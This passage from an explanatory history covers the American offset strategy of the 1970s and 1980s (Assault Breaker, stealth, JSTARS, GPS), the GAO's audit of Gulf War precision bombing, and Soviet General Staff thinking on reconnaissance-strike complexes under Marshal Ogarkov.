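The plan might have caused the nuclear war it was supposed to avoid. If Soviet forces were destroying NATO's nuclear weapons day by day, NATO's leaders would have had to choose between using the remaining ones and losing them. So even a conventional Soviet attack would have damaged crisis stability.

The Pact's reliance on later waves also gave NATO an opportunity. In the earlier example of 1,000 NATO tanks facing 3,000 Pact tanks, if the Pact's tanks arrive in three groups of 1,000 and NATO destroys each group before the next appears, the square law requires NATO's tanks to be three times as effective instead of nine. Lanchester's assumptions are no more realistic here than before, but they show why delaying the second wave could matter as much as building a better tank. By the late 1970s, American engineers were developing weapons to attack that wave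 before it reached the front. Soviet planners had some protection against this because, according to Glantz, by the early 1980s they intended to put more of their forces into a single first wave, with the manoeuvre groups inside it or close behind.

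## How did the American offset strategy of the 1970s work?

To stop the second Soviet wave, the new American weapons had to be accurate enough to hit individual tanks far behind the front. Pilots in Vietnam had recently shown how much accuracy mattered. Grant (2016) recounts in the Air Force Association's magazine that American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam 871 times without success, then wrecked it in 1972 with laser-guided bombs.

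A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with movable fins and a light sensor in its nose. An airman points a laser at the target, the sensor detects the reflected light, and the fins steer the bomb towards it. Laser-guided bombs were early precision-guided munitions, meaning bombs, shells or missiles that correct their course to hit a chosen point. Other bombs carried a television camera, and an airman picked out the target on a screen. Both kinds needed clear air and an aircraft close enough to see the target, but Central Europe is often cloudy, and Soviet columns would have brought anti-aircraft missiles.

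### What accuracy is worth

Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target that holds half the shots. If the misses follow a bell curve and scatter equally in all directions, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the target is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²).

When R equals the CEP, a bomb has a 50% chance of landing within R of the target. The chance that all n bombs land farther away than that is 2^(−n(R/CEP)²). Setting this to 10% gives n = 3.32 × (CEP/R)², so the number of bombs needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit grows with the square of the CEP. The table is for a small target that a bomb must land within 5 metres of.

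| CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 0.17% | about 1,330 |
| 50 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 20 m | 4.2% | 54 |
| 10 m | 16% | 14 |
| 5 m | 50% | 4 |

A bigger explosion can also make up for poor aim, but inefficiently, because the blast radius R grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling R, which takes about eight times as much explosive. Nuclear warheads had been the usual remedy for inaccuracy, so sufficiently accurate conventional bombs might replace some of them.

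Real guided bombs fit the formula only loosely. Most land very close to the target, while a few lose the laser beam and land far from it. The formula also assumes that the crew is aiming at the right thing.

### The lessons of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 with Soviet weapons, and American officers studied the war as a preview of one in Europe. According to War on the Rocks, the two sides together lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. Israel also lost about 100 aircraft in 18 days, many to Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles (Tomes 2015, *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth*). NATO was counting on aircraft to stop Soviet tanks, with nuclear bombs if necessary, and now had reason to doubt that the aircraft would get through.

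The war was also encouraging, because it suggested that an army able to see a target could usually destroy it. General William DePuy, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine, drew that conclusion in 1974. But NATO soldiers could see only the tanks in front of them, and by the time they saw them, they would already be outnumbered.

In 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and the Defense Nuclear Agency began the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, a study meant to give a president more choices in responding to a Soviet attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued in 1958 that deterrence was delicate, led one of its panels. The study concluded in 1975 that non-nuclear weapons with almost no miss distance looked feasible, and that they could do some of the jobs planners had assigned to nuclear weapons.

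The Pentagon's research was not well organised to build such weapons. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history that DARPA commissioned, cites former officials who said that there were too many programmes in the early 1970s, each with too little money. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, tried to set priorities. In 1976 he asked Congress for $4.2 billion for research on battlefield weapons, almost 40% of the research request.

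Harold Brown, a physicist, became defence secretary in 1977 and put William Perry, a mathematician who had run an electronics company, in charge of research. Perry told Congress in 1978 that guided weapons would let the United States deter war "without having to compete tank for tank, missile for missile". He wanted American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit whatever they could see, and destroy whatever they hit. Perry (1997) later said in *Perry on Precision Strike* that the strategy was "simply a necessity" rather than a great leap of brilliance, because NATO could not conceivably enlarge its forces to match the Warsaw Pact's.

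Brown and Perry wanted to make nuclear weapons less necessary for defending Europe without giving them up. In 1980 Brown told Congress that the United States relied mainly on conventional forces to deter a conventional attack. This was nearly the opposite of the 1953 policy in NSC 162/2.

### Find, track, guide, strike

A column of Soviet tanks 100 kilometres behind the front would have been out of sight of NATO's soldiers and beyond the range of their guns, and destroying it would have taken four steps.

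An aircraft flying safely on NATO's side of the border would find the column by radar. Echoes from moving vehicles return at a slightly different frequency from echoes off the ground, so a computer can separate the two. Crews testing the AWACS radar plane, which was built to find low-flying aircraft, noticed that it also picked up traffic on German motorways. The radar would track the column while operators at a ground station compared its reports with other intelligence and chose what to attack. A missile would then fly towards the column, guided partly by corrections from the radar, because tanks travelling at 30 kilometres an hour move 2.5 kilometres in five minutes and a missile aimed at their position at launch could miss them all. The missile would release small guided weapons, called submunitions, to find and strike individual tanks.

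The attack succeeds only if all four steps work. If each step independently has a 90% chance of working, the attack has a 66% chance of success. At 70% per step, that chance falls to 24%, and making one step perfect would raise it only to 34%. Perry's plan therefore needed radars, computers, missiles and submunitions to improve together, although different contractors and armed services were building them.

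### Assault Breaker

DARPA tried to build the whole chain in a programme called Assault Breaker. In 1975 Leland Strom, one of its radar experts, suggested guiding a missile to a group of tanks much as air-defence crews guide one to an aircraft. A study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked out the details, but DARPA did not fund the idea at first. Some of its staff objected that the project mostly combined existing technologies and would take a large share of the agency's budget. A panel of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers, supported the idea in 1976.

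Robert Fossum, DARPA's new director, approved the programme in May 1978 even though he thought the system "fragile". Congress was worried about the programme's management and initially withheld the money for 1979, so DARPA began testing with its own funds. It hired competing contractors for the radar, the missile and the submunitions.

| Part | What DARPA tested | What the services later used |
| --- | --- | --- |
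| Radar | Pave Mover, carried by an F-111 aircraft | JSTARS, a converted airliner, first used in 1991 |
| Missile | Versions of the Patriot and Lance missiles, with corrections from the radar in flight | ATACMS, an Army missile with no corrections from the radar, first used in 1991 |
| Submunition that flew into a tank | A heat-seeking glider from General Dynamics | A later design, BAT, in small numbers from 2002; cancelled in 2003 |
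| Submunition that shot at a tank from above | Skeet, from Avco | A cluster bomb dropped by aircraft, in service after the Cold War |

The General Dynamics submunition glided a few hundred metres above the ground and searched a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide and perhaps several kilometres long. When its sensor recognised a tank, the submunition steered into the tank and exploded. Skeet searched the ground as it fell, and if it detected a tank, it fired a slug of metal through the thin armour on top. Weapons like Skeet cost a tenth to a fifth as much as the gliders but covered about a fiftieth of the area, so the missile had to release them much closer to the target.

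DARPA first tested the parts separately. The submunitions found and hit targets in tower tests. A version that used very short radio waves instead of heat failed when dropped, and DARPA ended work on it in 1980. After the separate tests, DARPA planned to fire six missiles of each type. The first two would test accuracy with dummy submunitions, the next two would attack stationary tanks with live ones, and the last two would attack moving tanks with the radar guiding the missile.

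The results fell short of this plan. In the final tests, in late 1982, a ground radar stood in for Pave Mover, and the tanks were stationary. After several failures, five General Dynamics submunitions each scored a direct hit on a different tank, but the Skeets hit nothing. (War on the Rocks dates the successful demonstration to late 1981.) Van Atta and colleagues write that the last phase combined radar, missiles and submunitions, but also that the submunitions came from an aircraft rather than a missile, so it isn't clear how much of the chain the best result tested.

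DARPA had shown that the idea was plausible, and the next step would have been to engineer a weapon. General Donald Keith, the Army's head of research, told Congress that the heat sensor was still too big to fit in a missile warhead along with everything else. The weapon would also have needed the support of both the Army and the Air Force. The Army would have had to depend on Air Force aircraft for its targets, and the Air Force would have had to support Army missiles instead of attacking the tanks itself. One senior general told a DARPA manager in 1978 that the Army didn't like missiles. Both services also had other things to buy, including the M1 tank and the F-16 fighter.

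The Pentagon made the Army and Air Force develop a missile together in 1983, but the Air Force withdrew its staff the next year because it preferred a stealthy cruise missile. The price of that missile rose from $728,000 each to more than $2 million before the Pentagon cancelled it in 1994. The Army fitted its own missile, ATACMS, to a rocket launcher it already had, and armed it with small bombs that were meant for troops, supply dumps and missile sites and could not destroy tanks. The United States never fielded the complete system that DARPA had set out to test.

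### Have Blue and the F-117

Have Blue, another DARPA project, was meant to get aircraft past Soviet air defences. Radar waves weaken with the square of the distance on the way to an aircraft, and the echo weakens by the same factor on the way back. The strength of the echo is therefore proportional to σ/d⁴, where d is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how large the aircraft appears on radar. A given radar can detect the aircraft out to a distance proportional to the fourth root of σ.

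Small reductions in radar cross-section are therefore of little use. Halving it shortens the detection range by only 16%, but cutting it 10,000-fold reduces the range to a tenth. A radar that could detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 kilometres would detect one with this smaller cross-section at 20. If the aircraft flew at 900 kilometres an hour, the radar's crew would have about 80 seconds of warning instead of 13 minutes. The area each radar could cover would shrink to a hundredth, opening gaps between radars that had been placed to overlap.

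In 1974 DARPA asked five aircraft companies whether such an aeroplane was possible. It left out Lockheed, which joined late and won the contract in April 1976. Lockheed's engineers used equations published in 1962 by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, to design an aircraft of flat panels that reflected most radar waves away from the radar. It was slow and not very manoeuvrable, and it would have to fly at night. The Air Force saw little use for it and agreed to share the cost of the demonstration only if later purchases did not take money from its more important programmes.

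Lockheed built two small prototypes, which flew well enough that Perry ordered a combat version, the F-117, without the usual intermediate stages. The first operational aircraft arrived in 1982, and the Air Force had 59 at the end of the Cold War. Secrecy limited the F-117's value as a deterrent, because an aircraft the Soviet Union didn't know about could not deter it. Brown announced in 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard to detect by radar, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988.

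### Radar planes and satellites

The Pave Mover radar outlasted the rest of Assault Breaker. DARPA and the Air Force also tried putting a ground-surveillance radar in a stealthy aircraft, Tacit Blue, which made 135 flights before the project ended in 1985. Some members of Congress wanted an operational version, but the services thought it would be too expensive and its radar transmissions would reveal its position. They instead chose a converted Boeing 707, which became JSTARS and would have had to stay well back from Soviet fighters and missiles. It made its first full test flight with its radar in December 1988.

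In 1973, the Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of combining separate satellite navigation projects into what became the Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver compares signals from four satellites to work out its position in three dimensions and the error in its clock. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of ten billionths of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 3 metres.

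The first four GPS satellites were in orbit by the end of 1978, but the full set was not complete until the 1990s. Unlike laser guidance, GPS works through cloud and does not need anyone to point a laser at the target. However, it can only send a weapon to a given position, so it is little help against a moving tank. The cheap GPS-guided bombs that made precision strikes routine arrived after the Cold War.

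### AirLand Battle and Follow-on Forces Attack

American and NATO commanders planned for these weapons before they had them. In 1982 the US Army adopted a doctrine called AirLand Battle. Commanders would fight the first Soviet wave while striking the later ones, then use the resulting delay to counterattack, rather than mainly holding a line and moving reserves to wherever the Soviets attacked. The Army and Air Force worked out how to attack forces up to 150 kilometres behind the Soviet front line, a distance Soviet units were expected to cover in about three days. Air Force missions would reach about 300 kilometres.

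General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, proposed a related idea, Follow-on Forces Attack, for the whole alliance, and NATO adopted it in November 1984. Aircraft and missiles would delay, disrupt and destroy the later waves, while NATO's armies defended near the border. Unlike AirLand Battle, it didn't include counterattacks on the ground. It could work without destroying every tank, because a broken bridge or a blocked railway could hold up a division for a day.

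In 1984 NATO could do only part of this. It already knew where the bridges were, but according to War on the Rocks it lacked suitable ground-launched missiles, aircraft that could operate at night and in bad weather, and the means to find moving vehicles through cloud. The plan also risked a nuclear misunderstanding. One of the Assault Breaker missiles was a version of NATO's existing Lance missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead, so a Soviet officer who saw such missiles rising towards his rear area could not have known that the warheads were conventional. If the missiles stopped the Soviet army, NATO would have less need to use nuclear weapons first, but in the first minutes of an attack the Soviets might have mistaken them for nuclear missiles, with disastrous results.

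### The Gulf War as a test

In January 1991 the United States and its allies attacked the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. They bombed for 43 days and fought the main ground campaign in the last 100 hours. Much of Iraq's equipment was Soviet, so the war seemed to test the offset strategy, which had never been tried in battle in Europe. American casualties were very low, and television audiences saw videos of bombs flying through the doors and roofs of buildings.

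These videos gave a misleading picture of the campaign. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that 92% of the munitions were unguided. The other 8% accounted for about 84% of the cost of munitions. To check what the weapons had achieved, the auditors combined strike records from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study by an Air Force research group, with damage reports that intelligence analysts had written during the war. Only 357 of the 862 strategic targets had damage reports, and several kinds of aircraft had often bombed the same target, so the auditors could neither confirm nor refute many claims.

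The Pentagon had reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs hit their targets. The auditors found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and that the aircraft had only a 75% chance of releasing a bomb on a planned strike. They estimated that a planned strike had a 41 to 60% chance of hitting its target, so it would take three to five planned strikes to have a 90% chance of at least one hit. The F-117 was still far more effective against small targets than unguided bombing had been in earlier wars, but it was less reliable than its manufacturer advertised.

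Another manufacturer claimed "one target, one bomb" for its newest laser-guided bombs. GAO sampled 20 targets and found that each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four. Pilots may have dropped some of the extra bombs on targets that were already destroyed, because damage reports were slow to arrive.

None of the F-117s was lost or damaged, but this is weaker evidence for stealth than it seems, because they flew only at night and at medium altitude, where few aircraft of any kind were hit. At the average loss rate for all the aircraft GAO reviewed, the most likely number of losses over the same number of missions was also zero. The Air Force's favourite example was a nuclear research site near Baghdad. GAO reports the Air Force's claim that F-117s succeeded there after 56 F-16s had failed. But the F-16s attacked in daylight with unguided bombs, so the comparison can't separate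 the effect of stealth from the effects of guided bombs and darkness.

The results against moving targets are the most relevant to Europe. Two JSTARS test aircraft flew 49 missions. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, they detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles coming as reinforcements, and attack aircraft stopped them. This was close to what Perry had imagined, although aircraft attacked the vehicles instead of missiles. However, the search for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills, and more than 70% of the tanks in three Republican Guard divisions near Kuwait were still intact when the ground campaign began.

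### Were the guided weapons worth the money?

The auditors recommended that the Pentagon reconsider its planned mix of guided and unguided munitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* had already called an earlier summary of the findings terrible military advice. Perry replied that cost-effectiveness depended on the number of targets destroyed rather than the number of bombs dropped.

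Whether laser-guided bombs were cheaper to use than unguided ones depended on how accurate the unguided bombs were. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000. By the formula for accuracy, an attack with unguided bombs at a CEP of 100 metres would take 1,330 bombs and cost about $860,000, compared with about $120,000 for four laser-guided bombs. At a CEP of 20 metres, it would take 54 unguided bombs and cost only $35,000. The two methods cost the same at a CEP of about 37 metres. In a small sample of bridges attacked in the war, destroying the bridges took many more unguided bombs than guided ones, but the unguided bombs cost less in total, as in the 20-metre case.

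This calculation leaves out the aircraft and the people who live near the bridge. Dropping 54 bombs might take ten flights, each of which uses fuel, risks a crew and could have gone to another target. Perry was probably right about small, well-defended targets and targets in cities. The auditors had a good case that unguided bombs were adequate for large supply dumps and troops spread over open desert. The Pentagon later made much of the argument irrelevant by producing GPS-guided bombs that were far cheaper than laser-guided ones.

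The Gulf War was also an easier test than a European war would have been. The coalition had almost six months to prepare, the desert offered little cover, and Iraq rarely tried to jam the coalition's weapons and put up almost no opposition in the air. Even so, cloud, dust and smoke often interfered with laser guidance. Perry described the two forces as about equal, so the coalition wasn't outnumbered three to one. The war therefore showed that the technology could quickly defeat an army of similar size, but not that it could have offset the Warsaw Pact's numbers.

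### A strategy or a later label?

The phrase "Second Offset" dates from about 2014, but Perry told Congress in 1978 that guided weapons would help "offset the numerical superiority" that NATO faced. The study that began in 1973, the advisers' report of 1976 and Perry's testimony all described the same problem and broadly the same solution. Brown, Currie and Perry had all run the same research office, which had unusual power over the services' projects. They had much more of a common plan than a list of the weapons would suggest.

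But many of the parts were older than the plan or had been built for other purposes. Laser-guided bombs dated from the Vietnam War, AWACS was built to find aircraft, and GPS was mainly for navigation. Stealth was a separate secret programme, so most of the people working on Assault Breaker could not have planned around it. *Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) describes how analysts after 1991 began to present capabilities from the late 1970s and 1980s as a single revolution. Perry's account of precision weapons, stealth and reconnaissance as the three parts of one "reconnaissance strike force" also dates from after the Gulf War, when their success together had made them look more unified.

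Several administrations carried out the plan. Brown later said that Carter's administration had started the programmes, Reagan's had paid for many of them and Bush's had used them. But DARPA had already begun Have Blue and the study of long-range weapons under Nixon and Ford.

Perry and his colleagues were best at choosing which existing ideas to finance and protecting them from military services that didn't want them. That worked well for the F-117, which one contractor could build in secret for one service. The plane was operational within about four years of Perry's decision to build it. The approach worked much less well for Assault Breaker, which required the Army and Air Force to give up some independence. The Army didn't receive its first few long-range missiles with tank-seeking submunitions until 2002, eleven years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

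## Why did precision weapons alarm the Soviet General Staff?

Soviet officers took Assault Breaker more seriously than the American services did. Dmitry Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes an unprecedented run of articles in Soviet military journals, starting in 1978, on Western weapons that could find and hit targets far behind the front. Soviet military intelligence warned the same year that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise. By the early 1980s, the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers thought the new conventional weapons more ominous than the changes nuclear weapons had brought to strategy.

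### A third revolution

Soviet theorists used the term "military-technical revolution" for a change in weapons so large that armies had to change how they fought and were organised. By the early 1970s they had identified two in the twentieth century, the first brought by tanks and aircraft and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they announced a third, which they expected to come from microelectronics, lasers, automated command and guided weapons. Once senior theorists had agreed that a revolution was under way, other officers were expected to work out its consequences.

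Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, promoted officers who wrote about technology and became the best-known advocate of the idea. In 1981 he said that the main weapons systems now changed practically every 10 to 12 years. He often cited how mechanised infantry replaced cavalry as an example of a new form of war replacing an old one. In 1983 he warned that "inertia of thought" had become dangerous.

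The Soviet army also had an old theory that suited the new weapons. In the early 1930s Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky had proposed attacking an enemy through the whole depth of its defences at once, instead of breaking through one line after another. In a 1976 encyclopedia article, Ogarkov maintained that the general principles of these "deep operations" still held.

### The reconnaissance-strike complex

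Soviet writers called the weapon of the third revolution a reconnaissance-strike complex. It linked sensors, computers and precision weapons to hit targets soon after finding them. *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990) lists four components of the complex described in Soviet military literature.

A reconnaissance-strike complex has four components. The first is an automated reconnaissance system that finds targets and helps direct weapons towards them. The second is a mobile ground control centre that evaluates the reports, chooses a weapon for each target and calculates the aim. The third is the precision weapon. The fourth is equipment that locates the complex's own parts precisely, because a launcher that is 100 metres from where its crew thinks it is will tend to miss by 100 metres, however good the radar.

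A complex was a temporary grouping of radars, control posts and weapons that commanders would assemble for a particular task, and the same radar might serve two complexes at once. Soviet writers distinguished the reconnaissance-fire complex, which used guns and rocket launchers, from the reconnaissance-strike complex, which used aircraft and longer-range missiles. According to a Western account that Vego cites, a division's guns and rockets would cover targets up to 50 kilometres away, while armies and larger formations would add missiles and aircraft to reach about 300 kilometres.

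The main purpose was to save time. Soviet forces had previously looked for a target once before planning an attack and again just before carrying it out, by which time a tank unit might have moved. According to Vego's sources, a target should be destroyed within 6 to 10 minutes of being identified, and artillery could do this in 2 minutes in good conditions. If a vehicle can travel in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour, the area where it could be grows with the square of the delay.

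| Delay after the last sighting | Distance the vehicle could have gone | Area where it could be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 km² |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² |
| 6 minutes | 3 km | 28 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² |

A real column would mostly keep to roads, so the actual search areas would be smaller, but cutting the delay from an hour to six minutes would still leave a commander far less ground to search.

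Soviet journals cited American projects, including Assault Breaker and JSTARS, as examples of the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which a Soviet military dictionary called a foreign term. But Soviet writers often discussed their own plans by attributing them to the United States. Vego had little doubt that the Soviet Union was building such complexes too, though he thought they were probably less advanced because Soviet automated command systems were weaker. He thought the Soviet navy had done so first, by coordinating submarines, bombers and missile ships for attacks on American aircraft carriers.

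### Ogarkov's interview of May 1984

In May 1984 Ogarkov told *Red Star*, the armed forces' newspaper, in an interview that new technology would increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude" (translated by Watts, 2011, in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). He said this would bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

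He was comparing what the weapons could do to an army. He can't have been comparing explosive power, because a battlefield missile carried roughly half a tonne of conventional explosive, and even a one-kiloton nuclear warhead was about two thousand times as powerful. A tenfold improvement in the effect on an army was plausible, because reducing the typical miss distance to a little under a third of what it was cuts the number of bombs needed to hit a small target by about nine-tenths.

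Mary FitzGerald, an American analyst who read Soviet military publications for the US Navy, collected similar claims in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987). Soviet generals wrote that precision weapons could do many of the tasks of tactical nuclear weapons without contaminating ground that their own troops had to cross. Governments would also find them politically easier to use.

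Precision weapons threatened the Soviet army's plan to attack in waves. Spreading divisions out in waves protected them against nuclear weapons, but gave much less protection against weapons that aimed at each vehicle separately. Divisions waiting to advance would be on the roads for days within reach of NATO's planned missiles. Soviet analysts concluded that deep attacks might at least disrupt an offensive, and at worst affect the whole front.

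Ogarkov also thought that nuclear weapons were losing their military use. That November, in *Unfading Glory of Soviet Arms* (1984), he wrote that stockpiles had become so large and varied that no attacker could destroy all of the other side's weapons in one strike, and that even the few left could do enough damage to stop the attacker from continuing the war. He therefore thought that building more was pointless. He also thought that a limited nuclear war was impossible, because any use would lead to the use of everything.

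Much of this public article was propaganda, including its description of Reagan as a "stooge" of American imperialism. But Ogarkov had been making the same points about nuclear retaliation for years, and they would be odd points for a soldier to make if he only wanted bigger forces of every kind.

*Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation* (FitzGerald, 1986) compares how Ogarkov described a large campaign in Europe in two of his books. He mentioned strategic nuclear forces in the 1982 book but left them out of the corresponding passage in the 1985 book. FitzGerald took the omission as a sign that Ogarkov now expected such a campaign to be entirely conventional. He had also written that a conventional war "could" become nuclear, whereas he thought a limited nuclear war was certain to spread. Changes of wording mattered in Soviet publications, but they are weak evidence of what the General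 Staff would have done in a war.

The third consequence was that victory would depend on electronics. An army could have good missiles and still lose if its computers took an hour to pass on a target that the enemy's computers passed on in five minutes. Soviet theorists assumed that both sides would acquire the new equipment at about the same rate, which would give the advantage to whichever side first learned to use it. Ogarkov was less confident, and in the mid-1980s he wrote that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to reorganise the Soviet forces around them, and Soviet industry was behind in making the chips the weapons needed.

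### Zapad-81 and after

The General Staff tested its ideas in large exercises. In 1980 and 1981, Soviet commanders raised for the first time the possibility that a large-scale war might stay conventional. In the Zapad-81 exercise they introduced operational manoeuvre groups, whose raids behind NATO's front were partly an answer to precision weapons. Once a division had broken through, NATO could no longer attack it as it waited in the second wave, and the division could overrun the headquarters, radars and launchers that NATO needed for its deep attacks.

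The Zapad-83 exercise went further. Both sides had precision weapons, and Soviet troops practised defending against them, attacking the enemy's complexes and controlling their own. From 1984 Soviet forces also rehearsed defending whole theatres of war. Planners had realised that a defender with long-range precision weapons could weaken an offensive while it was still assembling. Adamsky points out that this was before Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, made defence a political theme.

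Soviet forces built parts of the complexes, including new artillery, unmanned aircraft and radars that traced enemy shells back to the guns. They had trouble connecting these parts. In Afghanistan, where the Soviet army fought from 1979 to 1989, commanders linked reconnaissance, command and fire in only a few local operations. That war was a poor test because the complexes were designed for tank armies and the Afghan resistance fought as guerrillas.

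The General Staff asked for more money for new weapons and more say over industry when economic growth was slowing. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) estimated that Soviet economic growth had fallen from 4% a year in 1966–75 to a little over 2% in the early 1980s, and that spending on military hardware had grown by only 1 to 2% a year since about 1976. If military spending had kept growing at its earlier rate, defence would have taken nearly 20% of national output by the mid-1980s.

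### Why did Ogarkov lose his post?

In September 1984 the Soviet government announced, without giving a reason, that Ogarkov was moving to other duties. *Top post?*, a newspaper report from that autumn, attributed his fall to a Kremlin power struggle, but added that *Jane's Defence Weekly* believed he had been given command of the Soviet forces facing NATO. When the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died in December, *Time* found Ogarkov's name in the tenth of 17 rows of signatures under the official obituary. The following July, *Shuffle in Soviet Military Under Way* (Smith, 1985) reported that Moscow had rehabilitated him.

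FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute among Soviet military leaders over new conventional technology, though many Western analysts thought Ogarkov had been dismissed for demanding it. Ustinov, Ogarkov's supposed opponent, had warned in *Pravda* in 1983 about American reconnaissance-strike complexes. Ogarkov's successor, Sergei Akhromeyev, gave similar warnings in 1985, and the military publishing house brought out Ogarkov's new book that April. Ogarkov was also chosen to command the forces most likely to need his ideas about war, so it is unlikely that the government had rejected them.

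The CIA concluded in 1987 that he had lost his post by pressing too aggressively for higher military spending. This is compatible with FitzGerald's finding, because party leaders could agree that the weapons were important and still refuse to pay for them. But the agency admitted that its evidence on the leadership's debates was fragmentary and mostly second-hand.

Adamsky puts more weight on Ogarkov's relationship with Ustinov, which he thinks was probably the worst between any defence minister and chief of staff in Soviet history. Ustinov wanted firmer control over the General Staff. Ogarkov had opposed sending troops to Afghanistan, disagreed with Ustinov about what to buy, and often outmanoeuvred him in dealings with other officials. Money and personal rivalry together seem to explain Ogarkov's removal as chief of staff better than a quarrel over the future of war does. He kept promoting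 his ideas from his new headquarters in Poland, with much less influence, until he lost that post too in 1988.

### Was the alarm justified?

Adamsky argues that Soviet theorists understood the military revolution before the Americans who were building it. He says American and NATO commanders saw the new weapons as a way to stop the second wave of a Soviet attack in central Europe, while Soviet officers saw a break with all earlier warfare. Watts recounts that in 1992 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began circulating an assessment of whether the Soviet theorists had been right.

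The Americans were probably the first to design the linked system, and the Soviets the first to build a general theory of war around it. American researchers began studying long-range precision weapons in 1973, while Adamsky dates the Soviet discussions to the mid-1970s. For a time, each side credited the other with the invention. Soviet writers described the reconnaissance-strike complex as American, and American specialists who read them took it for a Soviet idea with no Western equivalent.

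Soviet officers also overrated the weapons. Adamsky cites American sources who thought the Soviets greatly overestimated Assault Breaker. FitzGerald quotes a Soviet colonel who predicted in 1986, from what he had read about weapons programmes, that NATO's troops would be fully equipped with precision weapons by the end of the decade. But JSTARS was still a test aircraft during the Gulf War of 1991, and most of the munitions dropped on Iraq were unguided.

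The General Staff seems to have been sincerely worried about precision weapons. Its officers discussed the danger in classified issues of their own journal, wrote a secret five-volume manual on future operations, and ran exercises on the problem for years. They also had an interest in exaggerating the threat to get a bigger budget, much as the US Air Force had an interest in a missile gap. Secret papers can also be written to win money, but it would be strange to retrain an army for a threat nobody believed in. The officers seem to have foreseen where the technology was going but misjudged how soon it would arrive.

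The politicians were less worried, or at least less willing to spend money on the problem. Gorbachev argued that existing forces were enough to deter an attack for the time being, and put new investment into civilian machine-building. Some senior military theorists supported him, because future weapons would also depend on the advanced industries he wanted to develop.

### A quick victory in doubt

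Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on winning quickly. If NATO could delay or destroy the second wave, an attack was less likely to succeed, and Soviet leaders had even less reason to start one. The General Staff's new interest in defence also suggested that a Soviet attack was less likely. To this extent the alarm made deterrence more stable, years before NATO had most of the weapons.

But the same thinking could make a large conventional war look possible. A study from the Virginia Military Institute (2014) describes Soviet strategy from about 1977 to 1984 as based on a belief that such a war had a reasonable chance of staying non-nuclear. The stability-instability paradox predicts this. Ogarkov was certain that nobody could use nuclear weapons sensibly, which may have made him safer with those weapons but less cautious in the rest of his planning.

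Precision weapons also gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Suppose each side has 100 missile launchers, and each missile has a 10% chance of destroying an enemy launcher. If one side fires a missile from every launcher, the other has about 90 launchers left, and its reply leaves the attacker with 91, so going first gains almost nothing. If each missile has a 70% chance, the victim has 30 launchers left, and the attacker still has 79 after the reply. The example assumes that the attacker can find every launcher and that all of them can reload, but it shows why Soviet writers thought surprise was so important. They expected NATO to attack first, and Vego found that they considered destroying the enemy's weapons before they could be used one of the most important conditions for success.

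Vego thought that the Soviet interest in reconnaissance-strike complexes came largely from the need to destroy NATO's nuclear missiles and aircraft before they could be used. FitzGerald expected the new kind of war to spare the superpowers' nuclear forces, yet one of the Soviet generals she quotes listed the Soviet Union's own nuclear missiles among NATO's targets. Soviet leaders might therefore have had to choose between using their nuclear weapons and losing them, as NATO would have under a conventional Soviet attack. The alarm probably made a deliberate Soviet attack less likely, but it would have made a crisis harder to control once leaders on either side believed that war was coming.

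Ogarkov had expected conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones, but Russia, without the Soviet Union's economic power, could not afford them. *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, a study written after the Gulf War and released by the Pentagon, judged that Russia was unlikely to match American military technology for at least 10 to 15 years. Russian generals might therefore have to keep relying on nuclear weapons.

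## Why did the Soviet Union lag in microelectronics and computing?

Ogarkov complained that Soviet industry could not make the chips his new weapons needed, but the Soviet Union had not started far behind. The engineer Sergei Lebedev had a computer running in Kiev by 1951, when only a few countries had one. His BESM-6, which passed its official tests in 1967, performed about a million operations a second, and Soviet laboratories used it for two decades. In the early 1960s the government made Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, its centre for microelectronics. *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), by Gus Weiss, who had worked on computer exports at the White House, credits two former members of the Rosenberg spy ring with setting up the modern Soviet chip industry.

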